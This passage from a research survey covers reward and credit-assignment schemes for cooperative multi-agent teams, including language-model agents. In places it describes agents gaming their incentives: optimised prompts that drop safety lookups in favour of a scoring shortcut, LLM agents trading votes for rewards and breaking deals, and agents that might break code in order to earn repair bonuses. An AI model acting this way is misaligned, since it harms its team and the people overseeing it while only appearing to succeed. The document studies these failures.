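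### Social value orientation and inequity aversion

Another approach builds concern for others into the agent's reward and describes it as a social preference. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) gives the example of cars that must reach their own destinations without endangering or obstructing one another. It calls the simple mixture of selfish and social rewards "cooperative reward shaping".

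Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, uses an angle to express how an agent weighs its own reward against others' rewards. In the simplest version, with two agents, an agent's own reward is multiplied by the cosine of the angle and the other's by the sine. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it values both rewards equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other's. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, it helps if the tangent of the angle exceeds 2/5, or the angle exceeds about 22°. This is the same condition as keeping less than 5/7 of its reward.

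In their 2023 survey, Willis and colleagues describe experiments by McKee and colleagues that compared populations whose members all had the same degree of concern for others with populations whose members had different degrees. The experiments gave some evidence that the varied populations had more equal payoffs.

Inequity aversion makes the weight depend on who is ahead. In the usual two-agent form, an agent subtracts *β* times the gap from its reward when it earns more than the other, and *α* times the gap when it earns less. Suppose it is 10 units ahead and can give up 2 to raise the other's reward by 5. Helping would shrink the gap from 10 to 3, so the agent would gain 7 × *β* and lose 2. It therefore helps if *β* is above 2/7, which again matches the limit of 5/7 on the share of its own reward it can keep.

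If the two agents start with equal rewards, the same act leaves the helper 7 behind. The helper loses 2 + 7*α*, so it never helps. While an agent is behind, its weight on the other's reward is negative. In a software team, an inequity-averse specialist that had finished its own tasks would help a struggling teammate, but one that was behind would refuse to help the leader, even if the leader could make the best use of the help.

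That negative weight can still be useful if agents can punish one another. With *α* at 0.5, an agent that is far behind gains 1 overall by giving up 1 unit of reward to lower the leader's reward by 5. Willis and colleagues note that this can motivate agents to punish those who gain from selfish behaviour, so that selfishness is no longer an advantage. However, agents may also punish an agent that is ahead because it works well.

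Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested, independent agent has no reason to adopt a preference that lowers the reward it actually receives, whereas it could gain by signing a transfer agreement. This objection matters when different firms own the agents, but a designer who trains the whole team can impose either the preference or the agreement.

### Mixed rewards for language models

Most of these results come from small networks in simple games, and the best weights may not carry over to language models. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 on an almost fully common reward, and Jha and colleagues compared the two ends of the scale. Neither experiment shows how an intermediate weight would have performed.

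The formula suggests that a low weight might have been enough for Jha and colleagues' number-sharing task. If sending a number reduces an agent's own reward by 1% of what the others gain, helping is worthwhile for the agent in a team of four at any *w* above about 0.04. A weight of 0.3 would be well above this and would still tie most of the reward to the agent's own answer. However, sharing would have a smaller advantage than under a common reward, so agents might take longer to learn it. In the maze task, individual rewards already did about as well as the common one, so there would have been less to gain from a mixture.

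Anyone who runs this test will need to check how the program scales rewards. Many training methods for language models divide rewards by their standard deviation. If ten agents' results vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is about a third of that of one agent's result. Scaling the agent's own reward and the team average separately before mixing them would roughly triple the team's influence, so a stated weight of 0.5 would act like one of about 0.76. Scaling the reward once, after mixing, avoids this.

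## Rewarding each agent for its causal contribution

A mixed reward still credits an agent with results it did nothing to cause. A principal can instead estimate how much of the team's result each agent caused and base that agent's reward on the estimate.

### Difference rewards and the Shapley value

An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. Another version subtracts the reward the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action, such as waiting.

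The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the agent did, so an action that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. The agent therefore has the same incentive to help as if it received the full team reward. But the difference reward is less noisy than a common reward, because it leaves out results the agent doesn't affect.

The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley, averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. If *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* would produce, agent *i* in a team of *n* receives

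Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group that doesn't include *i*. The first bracket is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a programmer and a specialist produce 5 if the programmer works and the specialist helps, and nothing if only one of them acts. Helping lowers the specialist's payoff by 3, while working doesn't lower the programmer's. The specialist adds nothing if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. If it is rewarded with that amount, it declines to help, although the team would gain 2 overall. With a difference reward, it would receive 5 and therefore help.

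The agents' Shapley values always add up to the team's output, so Holmström's theorem applies to them. The theorem doesn't apply to difference rewards because they don't have to add up to the output. Here the programmer's difference reward is also 5, so the two rewards add up to 10.

A principal that paid these rewards in money would owe twice what the team produced. It could recover the extra 5 by charging fees that don't depend on what the agents do. A fee of 1 for the specialist and 4 for the programmer would leave each 1 better off. With equal fees of 2.50, the specialist would lose 0.50, so it would refuse to join. To set the fees, the principal has to know each agent's costs.

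The Shapley value can also reward too much help. Suppose the programmer now has two specialists, either of whom could write the missing decoders at a cost of 0.50, and one has already done so. A second set adds nothing, so the second specialist's difference reward for writing one is 0, and under that reward it does something else. Its Shapley value for writing the duplicate is 5/6, or about 0.83, because it adds 5 in one of the six joining orders, when it joins after the programmer but before the other specialist. This is more than its cost, so under the Shapley value it writes the duplicate.

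Difference rewards fail in a different way, because they measure the effect of each agent's action with the others' actions held fixed. If the programmer's work also cost 3, the project would cost 6 and produce 5. Each agent would still receive 5 as long as the other did its part, so both could continue even though the project loses 1. Under the Shapley value, each would receive only 2.5, less than its cost of 3, so both would stop.

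### Learning the counterfactual

To calculate a difference reward directly, a program has to run the episode again with one agent's action changed. Many environments can't be rewound. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem with a method called COMA. COMA trains a critic, a second network that predicts the team's future reward from the state of the game and the actions of all the agents. The agents need the critic only during training.

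An agent's credit, or advantage, is the critic's prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction for all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one:

*A* = *Q*(action taken) − Σ *π*(action) × *Q*(action),

where *Q* is the prediction, *π* is the agent's probability of choosing an action, and the other agents' actions stay the same throughout.

Suppose the 3 that the specialist loses by helping is subtracted from the team's output, so the critic predicts a reward of 2 if it helps and 0 if it doesn't. If the specialist currently helps 20% of the time, its average predicted reward is 0.4. The advantage is then 1.6 for helping and −0.4 for not helping, so training makes helping more likely. If the programmer isn't working, helping has a lower predicted reward than waiting, so training makes helping less likely. No one has to choose a default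 action, because each action is compared with the average for the agent's current behavior.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each of three to five units. An agent could see only as far as its unit could fire. They trained each method 35 times per scenario. This table gives average win rates.

| Units | Better of two methods without a central critic | Central critic, no counterfactual | COMA | Simple scripted rule |
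|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

The counterfactual comparison added 4 to 10 percentage points, but the central critic made a bigger difference in three of the four scenarios. With the mixed team of dragoons and zealots, the average COMA team did worse than a script that made every unit advance and attack one enemy at a time. Later StarCraft agents that were trained on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment, so COMA's results don't establish that teams need individual credit.

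### Information and computing costs

The three methods differ in what they require and in how fast the work grows with the team.

| Method | What it requires | Work for *n* agents | For 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | A simulator or a model of the reward, and usually a default action | One extra run per agent | 10 runs |
| COMA | The full state or every agent's history during training | One critic calculation per agent, no extra runs | 10 calculations |
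| Exact Shapley value | The output of every possible group of agents | 2ⁿ groups | 1,024 groups |

A critic that listed a value for every combination of actions would need 100,000 outputs for five agents with ten actions each. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input, so it needs only ten outputs, one for each action of the agent being evaluated. This works when the list of actions is short, but a language model can write an enormous number of different messages, so a program would have to estimate the average from a sample.

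Sampling also reduces the computation needed to estimate the Shapley value. For a team of twenty, the exact calculation covers more than a million groups, while sampling 50 random joining orders takes at most 1,000 runs. However, language models' outputs vary from run to run, so each group may need several runs.

The credit also depends on what the other agents do in the comparison. If the specialist is removed and the programmer carries on exactly as before, the team loses 5 units of output because the decoders are missing. But a programmer that received no decoders might write them itself, and the delay would reduce output by only 1 unit. Holding the other agents' actions fixed would then credit the specialist with 5 units for help that was worth 1, and the specialist would give up 3 units to provide it.

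### Shapley credit for language-model agents

Recent work with language models mostly uses the Shapley value. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses it to reallocate rewards among self-interested agents, to bring each agent's interest closer to the team's. In its two-agent example, both agents receive equal values. This always happens when neither agent can produce anything alone, so in such cases the method amounts to equal shares and discourages help that takes a lot of work in the same way. *Shapley-Coop* also acknowledges that agents often can't see the long-term effect of their contributions, which makes the value hard to measure directly.

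*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) treats each agent as a player and measures how much better the system performs with that agent present. It aims to turn these measurements into a training signal, which it describes as an open problem for teams of language models.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains tool-using agents on a sum of three rewards. Each agent receives a reward for the accuracy of the final answer, a Shapley-based credit for its own marginal contribution, and a reward for using its tools well. Depending on the weights, the accuracy reward, which is the same for every agent, can encourage help that a pure Shapley division would discourage. In the example of the specialist, a Shapley credit of 2.50 plus a fraction *w* of the full output exceeds the cost of 3 whenever *w* is above 0.1.

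### When training for success removes help

Rewarding agents for their contribution won't preserve help that a team has learned to do without, even if contribution is measured perfectly. If the recipient would have succeeded anyway, the help contributed nothing, so an accurate difference reward for it is zero.

Malenfant produced this situation by optimising prompts in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, where an agent can pay to look up the unsafe option in a teammate's case. The optimiser, GEPA, has a model review batches of its own reasoning and actions, with a score for each episode, and then rewrite its instructions. The feedback never included the hidden answer, but the model could work out from the scores over many episodes that the most valuable option in the standard game is always the unsafe one.

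With the optimised prompts, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its lookup rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. All three prompts the optimiser produced for Muse contained the same rule, to avoid the most valuable option and choose the next one. Some of the improvement came from better formatting, as the share of agents that gave valid output at every stage rose from 44.4% to 100%.

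The scoring strongly favoured this shortcut. A team that looks everything up and chooses correctly scores 0.55. A team that uses the cue saves the 0.10 fee and earns another 0.35 for answering its own questions, for a perfect score of 1.

Optimisation didn't always stop agents from helping. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 100% success with each of its three prompts, but it always looked up the danger with one and almost never did with the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol kept looking it up in every episode.

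Malenfant then kept the optimised prompts unchanged and altered the game. In one version, an option's value had no connection with whether it was unsafe, and in the other, the least valuable option was unsafe. Muse's success rate fell to 12.5% in the first version and 0% in the second, as did the rates for the two Opus prompts that relied on the cue. The Opus prompt that always looked up the danger stayed at 100% in both. Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of episodes with its original instructions, so both versions were solvable without optimised prompts.

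### A failure or a sensible saving?

Team success was very low in the reversed game, but none of Muse's agents chose an unsafe option there. They kept avoiding the most valuable option, which was now safe, and took the second most valuable. The game without any pattern was more dangerous, because the agents chose the unsafe option 25% of the time, compared with 4.7% under the original instructions.

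Under the game's scoring, the shortcut can give a higher average score even if the cue often fails. Assuming the agents still answered their own questions correctly, the cue-based team scores about 0.45 when there is no pattern, only 0.10 less than a team that looks everything up. It would average more than that team as long as the cue held in more than 18% of episodes. If the alternative were the reversed game, the cue would have to hold in more than 31% of episodes.

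Whether the shortcut is sensible depends on how much harm a wrong choice causes. Suppose the cue holds in half of the episodes and the rest have no pattern. The shortcut then averages 0.725, still well above 0.55. The extra penalty for an unsafe choice would have to exceed 1.4 to reverse this, where an agent's payoff in a perfect episode is 1. A penalty that large would be far too high for a minor software fault, but perhaps too low for a dangerous chemical instruction.

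A designer can usually tell that lookups have stopped but not whether the cue will keep working. The team could keep most of the saving by using the cue and occasionally doing a lookup to check it. None of the Muse prompts produced this behaviour, because the optimiser scored them only on episodes where the cue always worked.

### How CREDIT works

Malenfant's alternative is to train the prompts with the replay method that guards against lucky guesses. The full algorithm is called CREDIT, short for Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer. It still uses GEPA to propose new wording for the prompts, but changes the training episodes and the rule for choosing among the proposals. For a two-agent team, it works as follows:

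1. The program takes the visible text of an episode and creates four versions of it. In each agent's case, the unsafe option is either the most valuable or the second most valuable. The agents see the same text in all four versions.
2. For each agent and version, the program replays the episode with the lookup and again with each valid answer to the agent's own question. It regenerates only the later steps that the change affects.
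3. It subtracts the best score without the lookup from the score with it. The difference is the net value of the information, after the fee and the lost local reward.
4. The agent's credit is the smallest of these gains across the four versions, or zero if the smallest is negative. The agent must also have chosen the lookup in every version to receive any credit.
5. Training proceeds in four stages. The first three improve the prompts for looking up the danger, for writing the warning and for using it, while the program supplies correct behaviour at the other steps. The last stage runs all the prompts together and scores them partly on the credit.

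The stages address a problem that also affects difference rewards. If an agent looks up the danger but its partner ignores the warning, the team fails with or without the lookup, so the lookup earns no credit. Pairing the model with a reliable partner lets it learn what a lookup can achieve before the rest of the team has learned its role.

The number of versions doubles with each additional agent, so a team of ten would need 1,024 for each visible episode. An exact Shapley calculation for ten agents has the same number of groups. Malenfant optimised the prompts only for teams of two.

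The worst-case rule in step 4 is strict. Suppose both agents look up the danger and choose correctly, for a score of 0.55. If one agent answers its own question instead, the score drops to 0.20 when its uninformed partner guesses wrong but rises to 0.775 when the partner guesses right. The lookup raises the score by 0.35 in the first case and lowers it by 0.225 in the second, so the agent gets no credit. A partner that always guesses one of the two most valuable options will be right in at least one of the four versions, so the agent can earn credit only if its partner would otherwise be wrong in all four.

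This happened in practice. In the last stage of all three training runs, Opus earned no credit in any of its 32 validation cases, and Muse earned some in only 4, 6 and 1 of its 32. Both models could still stop training, because they could reach the required score of 0.60 without any credit. All their changes to the prompts came in the first stage, which instead compares the worst result with a lookup to the worst result without one (0.55 to 0.20 in this example) and so favours the lookup. The two models' successes therefore support the matched episodes and the first stage, but are hardly any evidence for the worst-case credit.

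### Results for five models

Malenfant trained three sets of prompts for each model and tested them on new episodes. In the table, "no cue" is the game in which value doesn't predict danger. The last column gives the percentage of opportunities in which a lookup improved the score over the best replay without it.

| Model | GEPA alone: lookups / success | CREDIT: lookups / success | CREDIT success: no cue / reversed | Lookup improved score: standard / no cue / reversed |
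|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 40.9% / 33.3% / 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.9% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 25.0% / 0% |
| OLMo-7B | 23.7% / 2.9% | 99.0% / 42.2% | 54.2% / 52.1% | 56.3% / 25.8% / 10.2% |
| Gemma 4B | 70.8% / 15.1% | 92.4% / 26.0% | 40.6% / 47.9% | 39.1% / 25.8% / 19.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% / 15.6% | 66.7% / 29.2% | 52.6% / 66.1% | 49.5% / 22.7% / 12.8% |

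CREDIT raised the lookup rate for all five models, and the two frontier models no longer depended on the cue. The smaller models still had trouble using the information. OLMo-7B nearly always looked up the danger and reported it accurately, but its teams still failed about half the time or more. Training the final decision separately used its whole budget without solving the problem.

The comparison with GEPA alone is less certain for the small models. In a separate evaluation of GEPA-optimised prompts, Malenfant reports average success rates of 42.2% for Qwen3-4B and 22.9% for Gemma 4B. By those figures, GEPA did better than CREDIT for Qwen and about as well for Gemma. OLMo-7B did better with CREDIT by either set of GEPA figures.

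The last column shows how much of the help was unnecessary. In the reversed game, an Opus agent without a warning would have correctly chosen the most valuable option, so its lookups didn't improve the score. They still counted against the team, which scored 0.55 out of a possible 1. Under CREDIT, the agents had gone from never checking to always checking. Always checking makes sense when missing a danger would be very harmful, but a principal that wants agents to help only when it is worthwhile would need them to judge when the cue is reliable.

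CREDIT led to a similar trade-off in some of the other games Malenfant tested it on. In one, agents drew on a common resource, and the prompts aimed at the group's welfare. CREDIT raised OLMo-7B's rate of efficient use from 1.8% to 29.4%, but team success fell from 99.7% to 58.6%, and the group's welfare fell slightly. But in a game where one agent reported a fact and another acted on it, truthful reporting rose from 27.6% to 63.3% and success from 27.9% to 62.0%.

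## Paying for the act of helping

Paying an agent for the act of helping avoids having to estimate its contribution, because the payer needs to know only that the agent helped. These schemes differ in who pays, what the payer has to observe and how agents can exploit them.

| Scheme | Who pays | What the payer must observe | How agents could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus from the designer | The designer | The helping act | Give help that nobody needs |
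| Gift from the giver's own reward | The agent that gives | The other agent's help | Accept help and give nothing back |
| Gift from a separate budget | The designer, who funds the budget | The other agent's help | Exchange gifts without helping |
| Learned payments to other agents | The agent that wants help | Others' actions and how they respond to payments | Hold out for a larger payment |
| Binding contract between agents | The agents that the contract names | The outcomes in the contract | Threaten harm to get better terms |
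| Principal that learns its payments | The principal | Outcomes or actions | Create situations in which the principal has to pay |

### The smallest sufficient bonus

An agent helps when *s* × *b* + *p* > *c*, so the bonus *p* has to exceed only

*c* − *s* × *b*.

The necessary bonus is the part of the helper's cost that its share of the gain doesn't cover. For the decoders, even the one-tenth share an agent receives in a team of ten lowers this bonus from 2 to 1.50.

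A principal can sometimes get agents to help by promising a payment it never has to make. In Malenfant's lookup game with a fee of 0.10, helping is the better choice only if the partner is likely to help too, because a lone helper loses 0.10 when it could have earned 0.35 by not helping. If the principal promises 0.46 to any agent that helps while its partner doesn't, a lone helper earns 0.36, and helping becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. Both agents then help, so the principal doesn't owe either of them the payment.

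At a fee of 0.20, the principal also has to pay each agent slightly more than 0.05 when both help, because each could otherwise gain that much by refusing. The principal has to promise a lone helper more than 0.55. In both cases, the agents must believe the promise, and the principal must be able to see who helped.

### Gifts between agents

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let agents reward one another as one of their ordinary actions. They report that gifting can greatly improve learning in a game where agents take from a common resource, although it affects learning in complex ways.

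*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two forms of gifting. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains. In budget gifting, each agent has a separate allowance for gifts in every episode, and giving doesn't reduce its own reward.

Suppose helping lowers the helper's reward by 2 and raises the recipient's by 5. With zero-sum gifts, the recipient could give the helper 3, which would leave the helper 1 better off and the recipient 2 better off. But once the help has arrived, the recipient does better by keeping all 5, so a selfish agent has a reason to give only if it expects the gift to affect what others do later.

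An agent loses nothing by making budget gifts, so it has no reason to be selective about them. Two agents with allowances of 10 could give each other their full allowances and each gain 10 without doing any useful work.

Gifts can help agents learn to cooperate even when the gifts aren't payments for help. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) adds zero-sum gifts to coordination games such as a stag hunt in which hunting alone brings a severe penalty. Agents that couldn't give gifts often learned to forage, the safe option, while those that could gave to each other early in training and learned to hunt together.

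*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* attributes this to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. However, in the paper's formal model, a gift adds the same amount to the recipient's payoff whether the recipient hunts or forages, so it can't change which option is better against a given partner. The effect of gifts must therefore come from how the agents learn, and gifts might not work for agents that simply calculate their best choice.

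An agent can also give away a fraction of its reward instead of a fixed amount. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent infers its relationship with every other agent and uses this to decide how much of its reward to pass on. This resembles the mixed rewards a designer can set, except that each agent chooses its own weights and can change them at every step.

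*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that this research treats gifts as numbers added to a reward rather than as resources that a task needs. A larger reward can encourage a coding agent to help with the decoders, but it can't replace a missing file.

### Learning what to pay

An agent that treats giving as an ordinary action may learn to stop giving, because a gift lowers its reward immediately and benefits it only after the recipient has changed its behaviour. Suppose a specialist helps a programmer 10% of the time, and each act of help is worth 5 to the programmer, for an average gain of 0.50 per opportunity. If the programmer pays 2.50 for each act, the payment is only a loss within the first episode, but the average gain rises to 2.50 if the specialist learns to help every time.

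*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) addresses this delay with a method called LIO. An LIO agent has a separate function that uses the agent's observation and the other agents' actions to set a reward for each of the other agents. The agent can't reward itself. Training adjusts this function based on how the rewards would change the recipients' next learning updates, and how their new behaviour would affect the LIO agent's own task reward.

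In the ideal version of LIO, the payer knows the other agents' parameters and how they learn. Without this knowledge, the payer can use a model of the other agents estimated from their behavior. A designer who trains the whole team could provide the parameters, but agents from different firms would have to rely on estimates. A recipient that understood the method could refuse low offers so that the payer learned to offer more.

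### Binding contracts between agents

A contract can solve the problem of a recipient that accepts help and then withholds the helper's reward. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), one agent proposes a rule that moves reward between agents depending on what happens, and the others can accept or veto it. The transfers add up to zero, so they require no outside reward.

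For the decoders, the contract could require the programmer to pay the specialist 3 if they arrive. Both agents gain from signing, and the programmer can't change its mind later. If the programmer proposes the contract, it could offer only 2.01 and keep almost all of the net gain. The right to veto protects the specialist from a loss but doesn't give it an equal share.

An agent will accept any contract that leaves it better off than having no contract, so the terms depend on what could happen without one. Suppose the specialist could delay the programmer's work, at a loss of 4 to the programmer. If this threat is credible, the programmer would pay up to 9 for the specialist to help and cause no delay, instead of the 5 that the help alone is worth. The contract would then reward the specialist partly for its ability to do harm.

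Contracts also worked well with the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, but their games listed every possible action and payoff in advance. In longer tasks, somebody has to decide which events the contract should cover. In the 2022 work, the researchers designed the set of possible contracts by hand.

### A principal that learns its payments

A principal can instead learn when to pay and how much. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a principal that offers an agent a new contract at each step of a task. The contract lists a payment for each possible outcome, and no payment can be negative. The agent sees the contract before it acts. With one agent, the method works as follows:

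1. The principal starts with any set of payments, such as zero in every situation.
2. With the payments fixed, the agent learns its best response. It learns the long-term value of each action apart from the immediate payment, then adds the payment it expects from the contract. This lets it evaluate contracts that it hasn't seen before.
3. With the agent's responses fixed, the principal learns which action it would be most worthwhile to bring about in each situation.
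4. The principal calculates the smallest expected payment that makes this action at least as good for the agent as every alternative.
5. The principal and agent repeat steps 2 to 4 until the payments stop changing.

If both sides solve their problems exactly, a task with *T* steps needs at most *T* + 1 rounds of this process. The method effectively works backwards, settling the payments for the last steps first. The result is an equilibrium in which the principal never relies on a threat that it wouldn't want to carry out.

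One of Ivanov and colleagues' examples shows how the smallest payment depends on what the principal can see. The agent can make an effort at a cost of 0.80, which produces a good outcome 90% of the time, or do something free that produces it 10% of the time. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays *p* for each good outcome, the agent makes the effort when

0.9 × *p* − 0.80 ≥ 0.1 × *p*, or *p* ≥ 1.

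The expected payment is therefore 0.90. A principal that could see the effort would pay only 0.80, so hidden effort costs it 0.10. The contract is still worthwhile, because it raises the principal's average gain from 0.16 to 0.50.

Underpaying the agent even slightly can be expensive for the principal. If the principal offers 0.99 instead of 1, the agent switches to the free action and the principal's gain drops to 0.06. Offering 1.01 would cost the principal less than 0.01 extra. Ivanov and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small margin to the payments, a method they call nudging.

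### Results in the Coin Game

Ivanov and colleagues tested a version for two agents in the Coin Game. One agent is red and the other blue, and coins of both colours appear at random on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.20 for one of the other colour. An agent helps by leaving the other's coins alone. It gives up 0.20 for each coin it leaves, and the other agent earns 1 if it later collects that coin.

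In training, the principal found a pattern of play that earned as much total reward as fully cooperative agents would, and it paid the agents just over 30% of that total. The researchers then kept the principal's payment policy and trained new agents from scratch, each learning separately. These agents followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations and reached a similar total reward.

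The payments were larger than one might expect from the helping inequality. Paying an agent 0.20 once for each coin it left alone would cost at most about 20% of the total reward. But the principal wanted its recommendations to be the best choice whatever the other agent did, which can require larger payments. Paying an agent not to take the other's coins might also reward it for standing next to them, so the principal would need to give it a reason to stay away.

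Ivanov and colleagues compared this method with a rule that distributed a constant proportion of the total reward. With the same budget, the constant rule produced a much lower total reward because, they explain, it paid too much in some situations and too little in others.

The size of this advantage may depend on the budget, because a constant proportion can be slightly too low to produce cooperation. If the rule works like the standard mixture of own reward and team average, leaving a coin for its owner becomes worthwhile only when the weight on the team average exceeds one third. A proportion of just over 30% could therefore fail even though a slightly higher one would work. Comparing the methods at several budgets would show how much of the advantage comes from better-targeted payments.

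The experiment also made the principal's job easier than it would be in many real teams. With more than one agent, the principal could see every action, so there was no hidden effort. The experiment also weighted a unit of the agents' reward ten times as heavily as a unit of payment. On a smaller grid, the method needed nudging to perform well.

### Paid cleaners

In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2024) let a principal recruit helpers as well as pay them. In their version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up, five harvesters could pick apples but not clean. The principal could add up to five cleaners, tax the harvesters and split the tax equally among the cleaners.

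A search program proposed a number of cleaners and a tax rate, trained agents under those terms, and used the results to choose the next proposal. The terms had to leave every harvester at least as well off as before and give the cleaners a return of at least zero. The best contract had five cleaners and a 4% tax. Each harvester's return rose from at most 30.27 to about 50 after the tax, while the cleaners' return was 0.28. Without cleaners, the apples ran out by step 150.

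This isn't good evidence for paying for each act of help, because a cleaner received the same amount however much it cleaned. Its fifth of the 4% tax was 0.8% of the harvest, so *s* in the helping inequality is 0.008. More cleaning therefore benefits a selfish cleaner only if it increases the harvest by at least 125 times what the cleaner loses by cleaning. The scheme works in this game because even a little cleaning can be very productive and cleaners have no apples of their own to pick.

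The comparison also combines the effects of payment and recruitment. The original system had no cleaners, so some of the improvement came from adding five agents to do a necessary job. The original five harvesters earned at most 151 in total. With a tax of only 1%, the total reward during training settled at about 150 with one cleaner and 225 with five, so the number of cleaners evidently mattered a lot. A comparison with five unpaid cleaners would show what the payments added.

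Higher taxes didn't solve the problem. With one cleaner and a 99% tax, the total reward was still rising at the end of training but had reached only about 100. Molina Concha and colleagues suggest that the tax left the harvesters with too weak a signal to learn from.

### Salaries and private deals

Paying an agent for holding a helpful role is different from paying it for helping well. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference with language models in a public goods game. Each of five agents received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied their contributions by 1.6.

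In some versions, one agent was the manager. It could see everyone's contributions and spend up to 10 tokens per round on rewards and another 10 on punishments. Each token cost the manager 1 and raised or lowered the target's payoff by 3. Agents elected a manager every five rounds and could send private messages before voting. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own total earnings.

The researchers compared an unpaid manager with one paid a salary of 5 tokens per round. They tested six models in groups of five copies of the same model, with five trials of 20 rounds per condition. The table shows the number of private offers to exchange votes for rewards per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent's turn in one round).

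| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The salary therefore increased the number of models that offered deals from two to five. The size of the effect is less certain, since Seyedin and colleagues didn't report how much the results varied between trials. Grok's rate corresponds to seven offers in 500 agent-rounds. Another language model helped classify the messages, and the researchers had not checked the classifications against human judgments.

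An agent might buy votes because a salary is worth 25 tokens over the five rounds between elections. An agent that votes for itself needs two more votes for a majority, so it could spend 12 tokens on rewards for each of two supporters and still be 1 token ahead. Each supporter would receive 36 tokens. The manager's rewards would then go to the agents that voted for it, whether or not they contributed to the pool.

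Agents kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the vote to the reward. Voters broke 39% of them and managers broke 33%. This is what selfish agents would do without a binding contract, because every token that the elected manager pays out lowers its own earnings. Repeated elections give the manager some reason to honour a promise, but evidently not enough. Itoh's theory of side agreements assumes that agents keep their promises, so it would be a poor guide to these groups.

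Some deals may still have helped the group. Groups of Claude agents offered many deals and also had some of the highest earnings. When a manager rewards a vote, the recipient gets three tokens for each one the manager spends, so the reward can raise the group's total even if it weakens the incentive to contribute.

It isn't clear how much the manager's rewards and punishments increased contributions, because the groups with managers could also exchange messages. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok contributed in 16% of agent-rounds without a manager and in 100% with one. In a separate experiment without managers, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen reached 62% with messages alone and between 56% and 76% with messages and a manager. Communication may therefore explain most of the improvement.

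### Needless help and manufactured problems

A bonus encourages needless help whenever it exceeds the cost of helping. With a bonus of 2.50 and a cost of 2, a specialist gains 0.50 by writing a second set of decoders that nobody will use. If the principal pays only for help that a teammate has requested, two agents can still profit by agreeing to request useless help from each other. Sending information cost nothing in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, so even the small bonus for sharing would have made such an agreement profitable.

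Making the recipient pay the bonus removes this opportunity. If two agents pay each other 2.50 for useless decoders, the payments cancel out and each has wasted 2 units of effort. Payments from outside the team are therefore easier to exploit than payments between its members. But a recipient that has to pay may decline useful help, especially if it can't judge the quality beforehand.

A bonus can also delay help that an agent would have given without it. In a team of two that divides output equally, the specialist gains 0.50 by writing the decoders at once, because its half of the output is worth 2.50 and it gives up 2 to help. Suppose it can earn a bonus of 1 by waiting for a formal request, and the delay reduces the team's gain from 5 to 4. The specialist then earns 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 by waiting, so it waits, although the team loses output. Paying the same bonus for unrequested help would remove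 the reason to wait, but it could also encourage more needless help.

The most harmful response is to create problems in order to solve them. If an agent can break a teammate's code at a cost of 0.10 and repair it at a cost of 2, a bonus of 2.50 per repair gives it a profit of 0.40 each time, while the team gains nothing. A principal could make this unprofitable by deducting 2.50 whenever an agent causes a fault, but it would need to know who caused each fault, which is again the problem of credit assignment.

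The experiments with learned payments and paid cleaners don't test this risk directly. In those games, coins appear at random and the river becomes polluted on its own, so the agents couldn't simply create more work for themselves. But in a shared software project, any agent that can edit a teammate's files can also introduce a fault.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Paying a helper for particular acts requires knowing which acts are helpful. When the other agent's goal is unknown, a designer can instead reward the helper for giving that agent more options, because most goals are easier to reach from a position with many possible futures.

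Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, developed this idea for a helper and a "leader", the agent it assists. The designer provides the helper's reward and needs to observe what the leader does, but not what it wants. They measured the leader's choice in three ways:

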